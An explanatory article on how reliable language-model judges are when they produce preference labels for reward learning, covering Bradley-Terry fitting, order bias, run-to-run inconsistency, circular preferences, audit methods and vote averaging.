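# How reliable preference labels from language models are, and what their errors do to learned rewards

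## How a language model's judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more of it. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write down a formula for "a helpful answer", so researchers often learn the reward from comparisons. An annotator compares two items, such as two answers to one question, and records which is better. That record is a preference label. A network trained on many such labels, called the reward model, can then score items that no annotator has seen.

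Human annotators used to do the labelling, and their labour is the expensive part, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces them with a language model, called a judge. In Constitutional AI, an early example, a model compares answers using written principles. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 19,500 judgements at under 7 US dollars for a cheap commercial model and about 82,000 dollars for human experts. The human figure is calculated from a price per unit of text, not taken from an actual bill, but the model would still be far cheaper if that figure were ten times too high.

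Human preference labels are also noisy. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level annotators compare pairs of answers of similar quality. Two people judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders, and their verdicts conflicted on about a third of the pairs.

A language model is also useful as a judge for agents in games because it has background knowledge they lack. An untrained agent that finds a key can't know that keys open doors, as Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Motif*, but language models train on text with many examples of keys opening doors.

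### From a pair to a policy

Training a policy on a language model's judgements takes four steps: sampling a pair of responses, prompting the language model to compare them, fitting a reward model to its judgements, and training the policy with that reward model.

To train a chatbot, engineers take a user's question and generate two answers, usually with the model they are training. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on the answers of 21 models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. A person preferred the second. In RLAIF, the judge receives the question, both answers and a criterion, and its reply becomes the label. The engineers then fit the reward model to these labels. It is typically a pretrained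 language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Training the chatbot against the reward model includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which engineers measure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions over answers. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect. Optimisation favours high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates, so a small average error on the labelled pairs can still make the chatbot's answers considerably worse. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the chatbot to the same labels without a separate reward model.

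Lin, Shi and colleagues (*Navigating Noisy Feedback*, 2024) apply the procedure to a grid world, a board of square cells on which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green target. The environment's reward is zero until the agent reaches the target, so an untrained agent has almost nothing to learn from. They sample pairs of consecutive states (3,500 pairs in the version with one locked door). For example, the agent might stand beside the key in the first state and hold it in the second.

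The prompt gives the judge a description of the environment, the task and the ranking criterion, a worked example with its reasoning, the two states in words, and a closing question. For another of their tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, the question is whether moving from the first state to the second is a good transition. The judge's yes or no determines which state ranks higher. A small network then learns to score states, and the agent trains with PPO on rewards computed from those scores. In the simplest scheme, the direct reward, the agent receives the score of each state it enters. Lin and colleagues warn that errors in the score can make exploration inefficient or trap the agent in a poor routine.

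### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and sets the chance of preferring item $a$ to item $b$ at

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}} = \sigma(s_a - s_b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a \succ b$ means that the annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the reward model's scores for the two items. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. For a chatbot, the reward model scores an answer together with its question.

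Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the state with the key in hand and 0.4 to the state before it. The score gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the judge prefers the later state is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the gap, so the labels don't determine where zero lies on the scale. This hardly matters for a chatbot that earns one score per answer, but it matters for an agent that collects a score at every step, because raising all the scores by a constant rewards the agent for wandering about. Lin and colleagues rescale direct rewards to an average of zero and, in most of their tasks, subtract a fixed penalty at each step.

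Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log P(a_i \succ b_i) + (1-y_i)\log P(b_i \succ a_i)\Big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled pairs, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the items in pair $i$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the judge preferred $a_i$ and 0 if it preferred $b_i$. In the example, a label in favour of the key adds $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ to the sum, and the opposite label adds $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$.

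The slope of one pair's loss with respect to its score gap is $\sigma(s_a - s_b) - y$. If the other data have already produced a gap of 3 in the right direction, a wrong label pushes to shrink the gap with a strength of 0.95 out of a possible 1, while a right label pushes to widen it with a strength of only 0.05. The formula treats a wrong label that contradicts a correct gap the same way as a right label that corrects a wrong gap.

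Some judges may also abstain by replying that they see no difference or have no preference. In *Motif*, the judge compares short text messages from the dungeon game NetHack and may choose the label "first", "second" or "none". Klissarov and colleagues treat "none" as a half-and-half label by setting $y = 1/2$ in the loss above. The loss for that pair is then smallest when the two scores are equal, so an abstention pulls them together. With the scores of 1.2 and 0.4, it pulls towards a narrower gap with a strength of 0.19.

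The alternative to a half-and-half label is to drop the pair, so that only the other pairs determine its two scores. Which is better depends on why the judge abstained. The half-and-half label carries information if the two states really are equally good, but if the description confused the judge, it wrongly teaches the reward model that they are equal. Klissarov and colleagues use both treatments. When their program finds no readable label in a reply, it asks the judge once more and discards the pair if the second attempt fails. When the two messages are identical (roughly 5 to 10 per cent of cases), it records "none" without asking.

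Fitting a reward model to a judge's labels can remove some of the judge's mistakes. In the grid world with one door, Lin and colleagues could compute the right ranking for each of 1,000 pairs. The open model Mixtral ranked 65 per cent of them correctly, and the reward model trained on its labels ranked 74 per cent correctly. Llama-3 8B, a smaller model, scored 54 per cent and its reward model 55, while GPT-4 and its reward model both scored 98. A single function fitted to thousands of labels can smooth out mistakes that point in different directions, but not mistakes that agree with one another. The percentages don't show whether Llama's labels were too close to random or its mistakes too much alike. These judges date from 2024, so the figures are no guide to current ones.

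### Four forms of unreliability

A judge asked five times whether a step towards the key was a good move may output yes three times and no twice. Giving different labels for the same prompt is called run-to-run inconsistency. It arises largely because language models choose their words at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much those choices vary. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 per cent of the time at temperature 1.

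Order bias is a tendency to favour the option in a particular position. If a judge picks the Ramaphosa answer when it comes first and the Zuma answer when the order is swapped, its choice depends on the layout of the prompt rather than on facts about South Africa. Feng and colleagues showed 1,120 pairs of answers to three judges in both orders. Llama-3 8B gave mismatched verdicts on 76.2 per cent of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3 per cent. Some of these mismatches must come from run-to-run inconsistency, since swapping the order also means running the judge again.

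Preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *ELSPR* (2025) traces such cycles to two situations: answers so close in quality that the judge cannot tell them apart, and answers that excel in different respects. As an example of the second, three answers might rank A, B, C in rigour, B, C, A in richness of detail, and C, A, B in vividness. A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three counts will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, without any randomness. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because they would require $s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A$. Fitted to those three labels alone, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score.

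Cycles and run-to-run inconsistency can occur separately. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that produces a new random ranking on every run has no cycles within a run, while a judge with one fixed cycle of preferences is perfectly consistent between runs. They then had three small open models rank people for housing assistance and emergency care. Qwen2.5-7B produced the most stable rankings from run to run on all four datasets, but also the most circular triples on three of them. Each run drew its own sample of pairs, so this stability doesn't come only from repeating the same answer to the same prompt.

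Labels may also change with details that should not matter, such as whether the description of a state mentions the door before the key. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tests for this with paraphrases and translations into several languages. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) measures it separately from run-to-run inconsistency and finds that harmless rewording of the answer being judged generally causes less inconsistency than judging the same input again. Rewording the instructions has a more variable effect.

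### Consistent and wrong

All four forms are failures of consistency, which one can detect without knowing the right answer. If a judge prefers A to B and, on the next query, B to A, at least one label is wrong unless the two are equally good. Feng and colleagues use this to set a lower bound on the number of errors, equal to the fewest labels one would have to change to remove every contradiction. Consistent labels can still be wrong, since a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same label each time the same query was repeated.

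A judge can be highly repeatable and still be biased or inaccurate. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for repeatability and order bias at temperature 0. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a coefficient of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest order bias. On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct labels, its agreement with those labels was 0.289 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a similar pattern in scores given to single answers. Llama-3-8B gave 97.3 per cent of the answers the same score in all three runs, but its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275. That study is small and all its answers came from one very weak model, so it adds only a little to the evidence.

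Consistency is still a reasonable basis for choosing between judges. Across thirteen models, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between how often a judge contradicted itself and how often it was wrong on a benchmark with known answers. But the correlation doesn't show whether a particular label is correct, and a reward model learns from individual labels.

Researchers disagree about what to do with labels like these. Some repeat each query and average the answers, because they expect errors to be random and take a split vote as a sign that the judge is unsure about that pair. Others change the reward so that wrong labels do less harm. Lin and colleagues, who also repeat their queries, reward the agent with the change in score from one state to the next. When the labels for two states contradict each other, their scores end up nearly equal, so moving between them brings almost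 no reward. A third group keeps the labels as they are and uses training methods that allow for noise. Some methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, for instance, prepare for the worst plausible distortion of the preferences. Still others distrust consistency altogether because they think the errors are systematic. If an error goes in the same direction every time, averaging cannot remove it, and the judge's consistent wrong answers look the same as confidence.

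## How the reliability of preference labels is measured

Choosing among these approaches requires knowing how often a judge errs and in what way. Auditors repeat the same prompt, swap the order of the options, reword the instructions, look for circular preferences, and compare the judge's labels with those of other judges, with human labels, and with known answers. Known answers would be the most direct test, but they are rarely available for the pairs that need labelling.

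### Repeating the identical prompt

The simplest audit sends one prompt many times and counts the verdicts. There are two common ways to turn the counts into a number. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the flip rate as the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, and $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the runs in which the judge favoured answer A, favoured answer B and declared a tie. The alternative measure is the chance that two runs disagree. If the judge picks A with probability $p$ and never declares a tie, that chance is $2p(1-p)$, since the runs can give A then B or B then A. A judge that picks A nine times in ten has a flip rate of 10 per cent, but two of its runs disagree 18 per cent of the time. When flips are rare, the second number is nearly twice the first,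 so one audit can report nearly double the rate of another for the same judge just because they define the rate differently.

Yagubyan used 29 questions in ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, acted as judges and compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The mean flip rate was 13.6 per cent, and each judge had a flip rate above 20 per cent on 8 of the 29 questions (28 per cent). Flip rates varied widely between questions, with a median of 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, and about a third of the questions produced no flips at all.

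The highest flip rate was 56 per cent, which means that the most common verdict won 22 of the 50 runs. Yagubyan calls this worse than a fair coin, but a flip rate can exceed 50 per cent only when there are more than two possible verdicts, and here ties were a third. The average flip rate of 13.6 per cent is the chance that a run departs from the most common verdict. Yagubyan takes it to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run, but the chance that two runs disagree is higher, up to about 21 per cent. That estimate ignores ties and applies the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the flip rate, to the averages for the 14 steadier questions (2.9 per cent) and the other 15 (23.6 per cent).

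Repeating a query with the answers in a fixed order detects only randomness in the labels. Yagubyan varied the order from run to run, so some of the label flips may come from order bias instead of randomness. Separating the two requires repeating the query several times in each order.

### Swapping the options

Suppose an auditor queries a judge on the earlier question about the South African president, ten times with the Ramaphosa answer first and ten times with it second. The counts below are invented.

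| | Ramaphosa answer first | Ramaphosa answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Runs preferring the Ramaphosa answer | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Flip rate | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that two runs in this order disagree | 18% | 48% |

Over all 20 runs the judge prefers the Ramaphosa answer 15 times, for a flip rate of 25 per cent. Now suppose the auditor had asked only once in each order, as most swap tests do. The two verdicts would contradict each other with probability $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. That looks like serious order bias, but two runs in the same order already disagree 33 per cent of the time on average. Only the other 9 points come from the order. With $p$ and $q$ as the chances of preferring the answer in the two orders, the general rule is

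$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{one run in each order}} - \underbrace{\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{two runs in the same order, on average}} = (p-q)^2.$$

Ten queries in each order are also too few to tell whether the order affects the labels for one pair. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least as large as 9 against 6 would occur about 30 per cent of the time if the order made no difference. Auditors therefore pool many pairs.

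In the swap test by Feng and colleagues, the third judge, Qwen3-4B, gave mismatched verdicts on 44.4 per cent of the pairs. The judges could answer A, B or tie. A judge unaffected by order contradicts itself most often when it chooses evenly at random among the three, which gives a mismatch two times in three. Llama-3 8B's rate of 76.2 per cent is higher than that, so it must be partly due to order bias. The rates for Qwen3-4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could come from any mixture of order bias and randomness.

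Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, ran the swap test on much longer texts, using creative writing that averaged about 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and medical reviews that averaged about 4,800. They tested eight judge configurations at temperature 0 and counted the pairs on which a judge chose the same position in both orders. GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7 per cent of the creative-writing pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6 per cent. On the medical reviews, GPT-5.2 had the highest rate, at 55.6 per cent.

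With only two possible verdicts, randomness alone produces a rate of at most 50 per cent on average, so the result for GPT-4o-mini shows order bias. The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain on its own, because the medical review dataset may be small. All its rates are multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests that it holds only 90 pairs, and the standard error would then be about 5 points. At temperature 0, however, a judge is unlikely to be random enough to reach 50 per cent.

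### Rewording the instructions

An auditor can also reword the question while keeping the items fixed. Disagreement between the two wordings again combines the effect of rewording with the judge's own inconsistency, because a judge that contradicts itself on an identical prompt will also contradict itself on a reworded one. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separate the two by sending each item four times, twice in each wording. They subtract the judge's agreement with itself on the identical prompt from its agreement across the two wordings. For a choice between two options, the expected drop in agreement due to rewording is $(p-q)^2$ averaged over the items, by the same calculation as in the swap example.

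The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, and 25 judges took part. The task closest to reward learning uses 130 pairs of answers on which human voters had a clear preference, with each pair shown in both orders. Rewording lowered agreement by 4.5 percentage points on average. The drop was 1.5 points for Kimi K3, 1.9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 13.1 for Llama 4 Scout. Models from one company share training data and methods, so Bellibatlu and colleagues group them when they estimate the uncertainty. With this grouping, they cannot establish that the average drop on preference pairs exceeds 2 points, the smallest effect they consider meaningful. The drop was much larger, at 18.1 points, when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and more than half of it disappeared when the researchers reduced the scale to high and low.

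Noise in a judge's labels can hide its sensitivity to wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty, the measured loss of agreement from rewording on preference pairs fell from 8.1 points to 1.2. This was because the judge agreed with itself less often on identical prompts (88.1 per cent, down from 96.5), which left less agreement to lose, and not because it had become more robust. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from results where agreement on identical prompts is below 90 per cent.

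An earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, put the correct answer first in every pair, so a judge that always replied "A" would have scored perfectly. One of the factuality prompts had also reversed the meaning of yes and no, which inflated every judge's disagreement.

Yagubyan reports a larger effect. Two prompts with the same meaning, each run 20 times on each of ten questions, produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. This figure is not corrected for noise, and a judge that is nearly evenly split on a question can give opposite majorities in two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt.

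A judge that ignored its instructions would pass a rewording test perfectly, so *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) adds a second test. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then label the behaviour safe or unsafe. In the first test, the researchers reworded the policy, and three human annotators had to confirm that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning. In the second, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. This changed between 32 and 71 per cent of the verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were responding to the policy's content.

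Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning should not change a model's verdicts. After subtracting the disagreement between identical runs, such rewrites changed 1.1 per cent of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy alone changed 9.1 per cent for DeepSeek. The verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, changed no more than they did between identical runs (−0.8 per cent).

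Weng and colleagues may correct too much for noise. They appear to compare each rewrite with the majority of three identical runs, which is steadier than a single run, but they subtract the rate at which two single runs disagree. This would understate the effect of wording most for the noisiest judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking of judges also depends on the policy. With a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected of the four smaller judges to the most.

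### Contradictions between labels

The tests so far examine one pair at a time. To find circular preferences, an auditor needs labels for all three pairs among three items. If ties are impossible, the three labels can combine in eight ways, two of which are circular. A judge that tosses a coin for each pair will therefore produce a circular triple 25 per cent of the time, and auditors should compare the observed rate with that figure. A judge that always ranks answers by length produces no circular triples, so the test does not measure whether the ranking is sensible. Pokharel and colleagues also showed that the best judge on this test may not be the best on the repetition test.

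The lower bound on errors from Feng and colleagues is the smallest number of labels that must change to remove every kind of contradiction. They compute it from 30 labels per question, which cover all 15 pairs among six answers in both orders. For answers of similar quality, the bound averaged 4.1 labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the thirteen judges, and 8.9 for Llama-3.1-8B, the worst.

Most of these changes are due to order inconsistency. When the two orders of a pair give conflicting labels, at least one label has to change, and Gemini's labels conflicted on 25 per cent of pairs, or 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question. That leaves only about 0.3 changes per question for contradictions between different pairs, and the figure for Llama is about the same. This doesn't prove that circular preferences are rare, because either label in a conflicting pair can be kept, and that choice can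 break a cycle without any further changes.

An auditor can also check the labels by having the same judge rate each answer on its own. Yagubyan did this with both judges, using a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings of the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet in direct comparison the same judges usually named a winner, often in all 50 runs. A judge can thus firmly prefer one answer while rating the two almost the same. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings matched its comparisons on 68.5 per cent of pairs when the answers came from models of different strength, and on 32.5 per cent when they came from the same model. Tied ratings may account for part of the mismatch.

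### Comparing judges with each other

Two judges can agree often simply because both favour the same kind of verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge assigned its verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

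The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions, or 76 per cent. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 questions and B on 8. GPT-4.1-mini favoured A on 17, and its other 12 appear to consist of 9 for B and 3 ties. Chance agreement is then

$$p_e = \frac{21}{29}\cdot\frac{17}{29} + \frac{8}{29}\cdot\frac{9}{29} \approx 0.51,$$

and kappa is $(0.76 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51) \approx 0.51$. The judges covered only half the distance between chance and perfect agreement, because both leaned towards A. Yagubyan reads the 21 verdicts for A as a bias towards the first position. But answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini and the order varied, so the judge may simply have favoured its own model's answers, a possibility that Yagubyan acknowledges.

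When two judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong, unless the items they are comparing are equally good. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, pairs of safety judges gave the same verdict on between 63 and 88 per cent of the items. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, nine models classified difficult texts and then had their verdicts challenged in conversation. Disagreement among the nine initial verdicts on a text was a better predictor that a verdict would change than a judge's own inconsistency was.

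Agreement among judges is weaker evidence of reliability, because judges can make the same mistake. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's estimate that nine frontier judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Comparing with known answers or human labels

A judge's consistent errors can be found only by comparing its ratings with an outside reference. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The candidate report ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered software syntax at length, but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max rated it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Asking the model again would probably have produced another high rating.

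Their results for GPT-5.2 on the medical reviews show that comparing labels with a reference can reveal errors that a consistency check misses. The judge agreed with the experts 41.1 per cent of the time, averaged over both orders. If the dataset has 90 pairs and the judge declared no ties, it contradicted itself on 50 of them, and each of those counts as half right. It must then have agreed with the experts on only 12 of the 40 pairs where its preference survived the swap. On this small dataset, that puts agreement with the experts at 30 per cent for its consistent labels, compared with 50 per cent for its inconsistent ones.

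Human labels are an imperfect reference. Suppose the reference is right with probability $r$, the judge is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability $ar + (1-a)(1-r)$. If the reference is right 80 per cent of the time, a flawless judge agrees with it only 80 per cent of the time, and a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with it 74 per cent of the time. When the errors are not independent, agreement can overstate the judge's accuracy. The human voters behind the preference task in JudgeSense chose the longer answer in roughly 70 per cent of usable comparisons, so a judge that also favours longer answers gains agreement without judging quality any better.

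### Why temperature zero does not remove inconsistency

At temperature 0 a language model should choose the most probable next token at every step, so the same prompt should give the same label. In Yagubyan's test this setting reduced the flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining flips come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic and from the way a provider processes requests in batches. These small differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Order bias may also cause some of the flips. If the order of the answers still varied in this test, a deterministic judge that always chose the first answer would flip about half the time, and one question had a flip rate of exactly 50 per cent.

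Audits that repeat an identical prompt avoid this problem but still find disagreement. On the preference pairs in JudgeSense, Llama 3.3 70B repeated its label every time at temperature 0, DeepSeek V4 Pro 89.6 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 82.7 per cent. In *Jagged Judges*, repeated verdicts differed from the first in 1.1 per cent of trials for Claude 4.6 Opus and 11.7 per cent for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, although models that don't accept a temperature setting ran at their default. Weng and colleagues found disagreement in 0.7 to 6.8 per cent of pairs of runs. None of these studies tested what causes the disagreement.

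Temperature 0 can also make a judge's preference look stronger than it is. A judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.55 and "B" 0.45 as its first token will output A on every run if the computation is exact, so the repeated labels don't show how close the decision was.

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

A judge's overall inconsistency changes little when the same test is repeated. Feng and colleagues ran their benchmark ten times with Qwen3-4B, and the model's rate of conflicting pairs had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Inconsistency varies widely between different tests, as the results for two OpenAI models show.

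| Judge | Audit | Items | What counts as inconsistent | Temperature | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yagubyan | Two good answers | Run departs from the most common verdict | 1 | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yagubyan | Two good answers | Run departs from the most common verdict | 0 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Feng and colleagues | Answers from models of different strength | Verdicts conflict after a swap | Default | 16.4% |
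| GPT-4o-mini | Feng and colleagues | Answers from one model | Verdicts conflict after a swap | Default | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chen and colleagues | Creative writing | Same position chosen in both orders | 0 | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Chen and colleagues | Creative writing | Same position chosen in both orders | 0 | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Chen and colleagues | Medical reviews | Same position chosen in both orders | 0 | 55.6% |
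| GPT-5.2 | *Jagged Judges* | Difficult texts to classify | Verdict changes when two arguments swap places | 0 where accepted | 2.9% |

The choice of pairs probably matters most. The second result from Feng and colleagues is closest to chatbot training, where both answers usually come from the same model. In that result, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of conflicting pairs also rose, from 7.2 to 25.0 per cent. The low figure for GPT-5.2 in *Jagged Judges* comes from a different kind of task, in which the judge classified a text and the auditors swapped two arguments about it. Some verdicts were on a five-point scale, where only a move of two or more points counted as a change.

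The worst figures come from old or small models. The 78.7 and 76.2 per cent are for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 8B, both from 2024. Newer frontier models did much better in *Jagged Judges*, where swapping the arguments changed 1.9 per cent of verdicts for GPT-5.4, 2.0 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus and 4.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But these verdicts are classifications, as are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

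There is little evidence on how reliably recent models label preference pairs. JudgeSense covers Kimi K3, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro but no OpenAI model, and its run with Claude Opus 4.7 stopped at 170 of 260 comparisons when the money ran out. The six audits report no named results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

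## Asking repeatedly and averaging the answers

When a language model judge gives conflicting labels, an engineer can query it again and average the answers. This works poorly with human annotators because, as Feng and colleagues recognised, they may remember their first answer, whereas a language model answers each new query without seeing its earlier answers.

Besides cancelling noise, averaging can show how consistently a judge prefers one option to another. Suppose a judge prefers the state in which the agent holds the key in ten runs out of ten, but splits five to five on whether a step to the left was progress. With a single query about each pair, the two labels would seem equally certain. Ten queries show that the second label is a guess, so training can give it less weight. Lin and colleagues base their method on this idea, using the share of runs that favour an option as the judge's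 confidence in it.

Vote counts can help identify which labels to trust only if some pairs flip more often than others. In Yagubyan's audit, about half of the questions accounted for most of the flips, so a split vote does seem to carry information about the pair. This doesn't establish whether labels with split votes are also more likely to be wrong.

### The confidence-weighted loss

Let $c$ be the share of queries in which the judge prefers item $a$ to item $b$. Lin and colleagues put $c$ where the plain label of 1 or 0 stood in the cross-entropy loss. For a single pair with score gap $d = s_a - s_b$, the loss becomes

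$$\ell(d) = -c\,\log \sigma(d) - (1-c)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The slope is now $\sigma(d) - c$, so the loss is smallest where $\sigma(d) = c$, and solving for the gap gives

$$d^* = \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

At this gap, the reward model's predicted probability that $a$ is preferred equals the share of runs in which the judge preferred it. The right-hand side is the log-odds of $c$.

| Share of queries preferring $a$ | Score gap with the smallest loss |
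|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 1 | None: the loss keeps falling as the gap grows |

The gap grows faster than the confidence, so Lin and colleagues are not quite right to describe it as "proportional to the confidence". Raising the confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, a factor of 1.5, multiplies the gap by 5.4. At a confidence of 1, only the network and the length of training limit the gap.

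This matters when there are few queries. A judge that prefers $a$ with probability 0.9 will choose $a$ in all five of five queries 59 per cent of the time, and each unanimous batch then has the same effect as complete certainty would. A standard remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side. Five votes out of five then count as six out of seven, which gives a gap of 1.79.

Lin and colleagues prove that the new loss equals the ordinary loss on a dataset that lists every reply as a separate label, so it needs no new training code. The equality also means that a single reply moves the scores, on average, in the same direction as the mean of many replies. Asking repeatedly reduces the scatter of the labels around the judge's underlying preference but does not change that preference.

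### When a split vote makes two scores equal

Lin and colleagues' main theorem is that the scores of two states converge as the judge's ranking of them becomes less consistent. The proof considers one pair in isolation. As $c$ approaches 0.5, the pair's loss approaches the loss for an abstention, whose label is split evenly between the two states. That loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. An agent rewarded with the change in score then earns nothing by moving between the two states.

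The proof holds the loss on all other pairs fixed, but that loss depends on the same scores. For example, a judge comparing three states, each with its own score, might split evenly between A and B but prefer C to A in 90 per cent of queries and B to C in 90 per cent. Fitted to the last two pairs alone, the scores would put B above A by 2.20 + 2.20, or about 4.4. Adding the split pair, with all three weighted equally, reduces the gap that minimises the total loss to 1.15, about a quarter as large. These scores still predict a 76 per cent preference for B over A.

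With a neural network, the scores of different states depend on each other even more. Once the network has learned from other pairs that holding a key is good, it raises the score of every state with a key, including states where the judge showed no clear preference. This pooling often helps, and it corrected some of Mixtral's mistakes in the grid world. But the theorem guarantees a neutral reward only for a pair whose scores no other label affects.

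Lin and colleagues illustrate the effect with maps of MultiLock, their grid world with two locked doors. Each cell on a map shows the score of the state in which the agent stands there. When every label was correct and had 100 per cent confidence, the scores changed smoothly from the starting room to the final room, roughly along the right path. When every pair had 50 per cent confidence, the map was flat. When the researchers set confidence to 50 per cent only for pairs inside one block of cells, the scores outside the block kept their gradual slope. The researchers assigned the confidences themselves rather than taking them from a judge, so the maps show only that the loss works as intended.

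### What a majority vote gains

Another way to combine the replies is to keep only the most common one. If a judge is right on each query with probability $a$, its errors are independent, and $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, a^k (1-a)^{n-k}.$$

| Queries | Judge right 60% of the time | Judge right 75% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time |
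|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 96.6% | over 99.9% |

Averaging improves a weak judge slowly, even though weak judges need the most improvement. Raising a judge's accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent takes about 65 queries per pair. If a judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, averaging lowers its accuracy to 32 per cent with five queries and 25 per cent with eleven.

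The formula has to hold for each pair separately. A judge that gives the right answer every time on 60 per cent of the pairs and the wrong answer every time on the rest also has an accuracy of 60 per cent, but asking it repeatedly will not improve that. Real judges fall between these extremes.

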